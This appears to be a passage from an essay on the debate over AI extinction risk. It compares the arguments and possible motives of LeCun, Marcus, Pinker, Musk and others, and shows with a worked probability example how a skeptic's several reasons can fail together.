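Marcus's post of September 10, 2026 has a title that LeCun could have written, but it relies mainly on a different argument. Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and he says they aren't superintelligent yet, although he presumes they eventually will be. He sets both points aside and asks how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill *every* human. He has never seen a worried researcher answer this well, and he thinks most of them know little about how wars work. In 2025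 he pointed out that people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet.

| Question | LeCun | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models alone lead to human-level AI? | No | No |
| Will superintelligence come eventually? | Yes | Presumably |
| What does the weakness of today's AI suggest? | There is little to fear from it | It is dangerous to rely on |
| Main reason for doubting extinction | People will design and correct the machines | Killing everyone is extremely hard |
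| Risk of extinction | Not worried "at all" | About 3 percent in July 2025; not by 2030 |
| Policy | Opposes slowing development | Wants binding regulation |

On October 5, 2026, Marcus warned that AI will cost human lives and that companies can't regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Even a 3 percent chance of extinction would be about eight times the 0.38 percent that a group of superforecasters and experts gave for this century (The Irish Times, 2026, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*). So someone who doubts language models may dismiss the risk or worry about it considerably.

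The psychologist Steven Pinker is another skeptic with no AI company to protect. Alexander's letter quotes him doubting in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially, after similar doubts about earlier models. Pinker's more basic objection, which he has kept as the models improved, is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if intelligence is hard to define. Alexander is an opponent and chose the quotations, but they suggest that Pinker based his forecasts on his view of intelligence and changed that view little when they failed.

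### Who gains from which view?

LeCun has obvious interests in this debate. Meta employed him for twelve years, and for much of that time it released its AI models openly and stood to lose from strict rules on open releases. His start-up, AMI Labs, now competes with the companies that issue the warnings. According to Perfil, he argues that panic leads to laws that suffocate small start-ups and open-source software. He may well be right, but such laws could also hurt his own start-up.

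In May 2026, LeCun said "Don't listen to CEOs," because they "have a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful (Fortune, 2026). He was talking mainly about forecasts of job losses, and told people to listen to economists instead. The same reasoning would apply to his own claims about rival technology, since he is executive chairman of AMI Labs. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he gives a less self-interested reason for speaking out, saying that fear of extinction is making some teenagers depressed.

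Reputation may matter as much as money. By 2019 the argument had become personal, and LeCun complained in the Facebook thread that Russell had called him stupid in a magazine interview. If Altay and Mercier are right that people rationalize to protect their standing, then a decade of public argument makes it harder for anyone to give in. Hinton and Bengio had said less in public against the danger, so they risked less of their reputation by changing sides.

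Worried researchers have interests of their own. Marcus estimates in his September post that they have received close to a billion dollars in funding, perhaps more. He also accuses them of enriching the companies they fear, because investors take each warning as a sign of the technology's power. He adds in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that their claims helped persuade the US government that it had to have these systems. The technology critic Marx thinks the warnings help the industry make money, as he argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

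That charge has become more pointed since Anthropic decided to go public. According to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked copy of its prospectus warns that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The sentence is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks and lawyers prefer to list too many. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings were the "worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He calls Dario Amodei deluded but also, as Perfil notes, honest.

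Marcus also thinks that at least some people at the companies believe what they say. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's description of the labs' thinking is plausible, although he disagrees with Coxon about timing. So two of the best-known critics of the warnings reject the simplest cynical explanation, that nobody at the companies believes them.

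LeCun prefers to blame ideology. He calls effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI risk, "super toxic" and says its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". In *AI #189*, the newsletter writer Zvi, who is worried about AI risk himself, sees such attacks as a strategy to discredit everyone connected with AI safety. Effective altruism probably does influence who works on the problem and what they read. But people also choose jobs and movements because of what they already believe, so someone who thought AI safety was trivial would be unlikely to spend a career on it.

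Prospect suggests vanity as a motive for taking the risk seriously, because if AI could end the world, the people who build it must be geniuses. But vanity can explain almost any opinion. A skeptic can enjoy being the only one of three famous prizewinners who stays level-headed, and Bengio's account shows that pride in one's work can also lead a researcher to deny the danger.

| Alleged motive | Whom it concerns | What it doesn't explain |
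|---|---|---|
| Start-up and rival technology | LeCun | He held the same view long before AMI Labs existed |
| Open-source interests | LeCun | His arguments about drives, which have nothing to do with who may release a model |
| Pride in the field | LeCun, Ng | Why Hinton and Bengio, who share it, became worried |
| Funding for safety work | Safety organizations | Why some people worried before there was much funding |
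| Ideology | Lab employees, Amodei | Why Vardi signed the extinction statement |
| Stock offering | Anthropic | Why Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, before Anthropic existed |

Musk's statements show how hard it can be to infer people's views from their business interests. In 2014 he warned that "we are summoning the demon" with AI. By July 2025, when he owned an AI company, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His business could explain that change, but in September 2026, while still running the company, he supported Amodei's call to slow down. A slowdown might also have helped a company that was behind its rivals, so this second reversal doesn't settle his motives.

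The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that predictions are "wishful", influenced by people's desires, and that some forecasters may not believe what they say. She also said that executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are. Even if everyone is honest, the two sides could disagree because they differ in how much risk they are willing to accept.

### When reasons contradict each other

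Another sign of rationalization is people reaching the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. For example, LeCun's argument that intelligence and goals are separate contradicts Mitchell's argument that a superintelligence would need humanlike values.

The contradiction between their reasons is not evidence that either person is insincere. One juror may vote to acquit because she thinks the defendant was elsewhere, and another because he thinks the defendant acted in self-defense, and both may be sincere. The contradiction matters for someone who hears both reasons and feels twice as reassured. If two claims can't both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, so nobody can consistently put 80 percent on each.

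Both reassurances can also fail together, which is what Russell and Bostrom fear.

Reasons that don't contradict each other may still share a weakness. Suppose a skeptic has four reasons, any one of which would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and each is 80 percent likely to hold. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

If they stand or fall together, the chance is 20 percent, which is 125 times as high. To see what happens in between, let s be the chance that some shared assumption ties the four reasons together, so that they all hold or all fail. Then

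P(all four fail) = s × 0.2 + (1 − s) × 0.0016

| Chance that the reasons share one fate (s) | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% |

Even a 10 percent chance that the reasons all hold or all fail together raises the result thirteenfold. These figures are the chance that none of the reasons protects people, not the chance of extinction. A dangerous machine might still fail, or leave survivors, as Marcus expects. The example also favors the skeptic, because some of the real reasons would not be enough by themselves to protect people.

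Several of LeCun's reasons assume that progress will be gradual. If AI improved much faster than he expects, it might learn to plan before anyone was ready, engineers would have less time to learn from small failures, and defensive AI might arrive too late. But his argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

Rationalization can also make reasons depend on one another. If someone accepts four arguments mainly because they support a conclusion he likes, the same wish may have led him to overrate all of them. Suppose each is only 60 percent likely to hold. The chance that all four fail is then 2.6 percent if they are independent, but 40 percent if they all hold or fail together. The same problem arises when a worried researcher counts each of four routes to extinction as further support, though all of them assume that AI will become extremely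 capable before anyone learns to control it.
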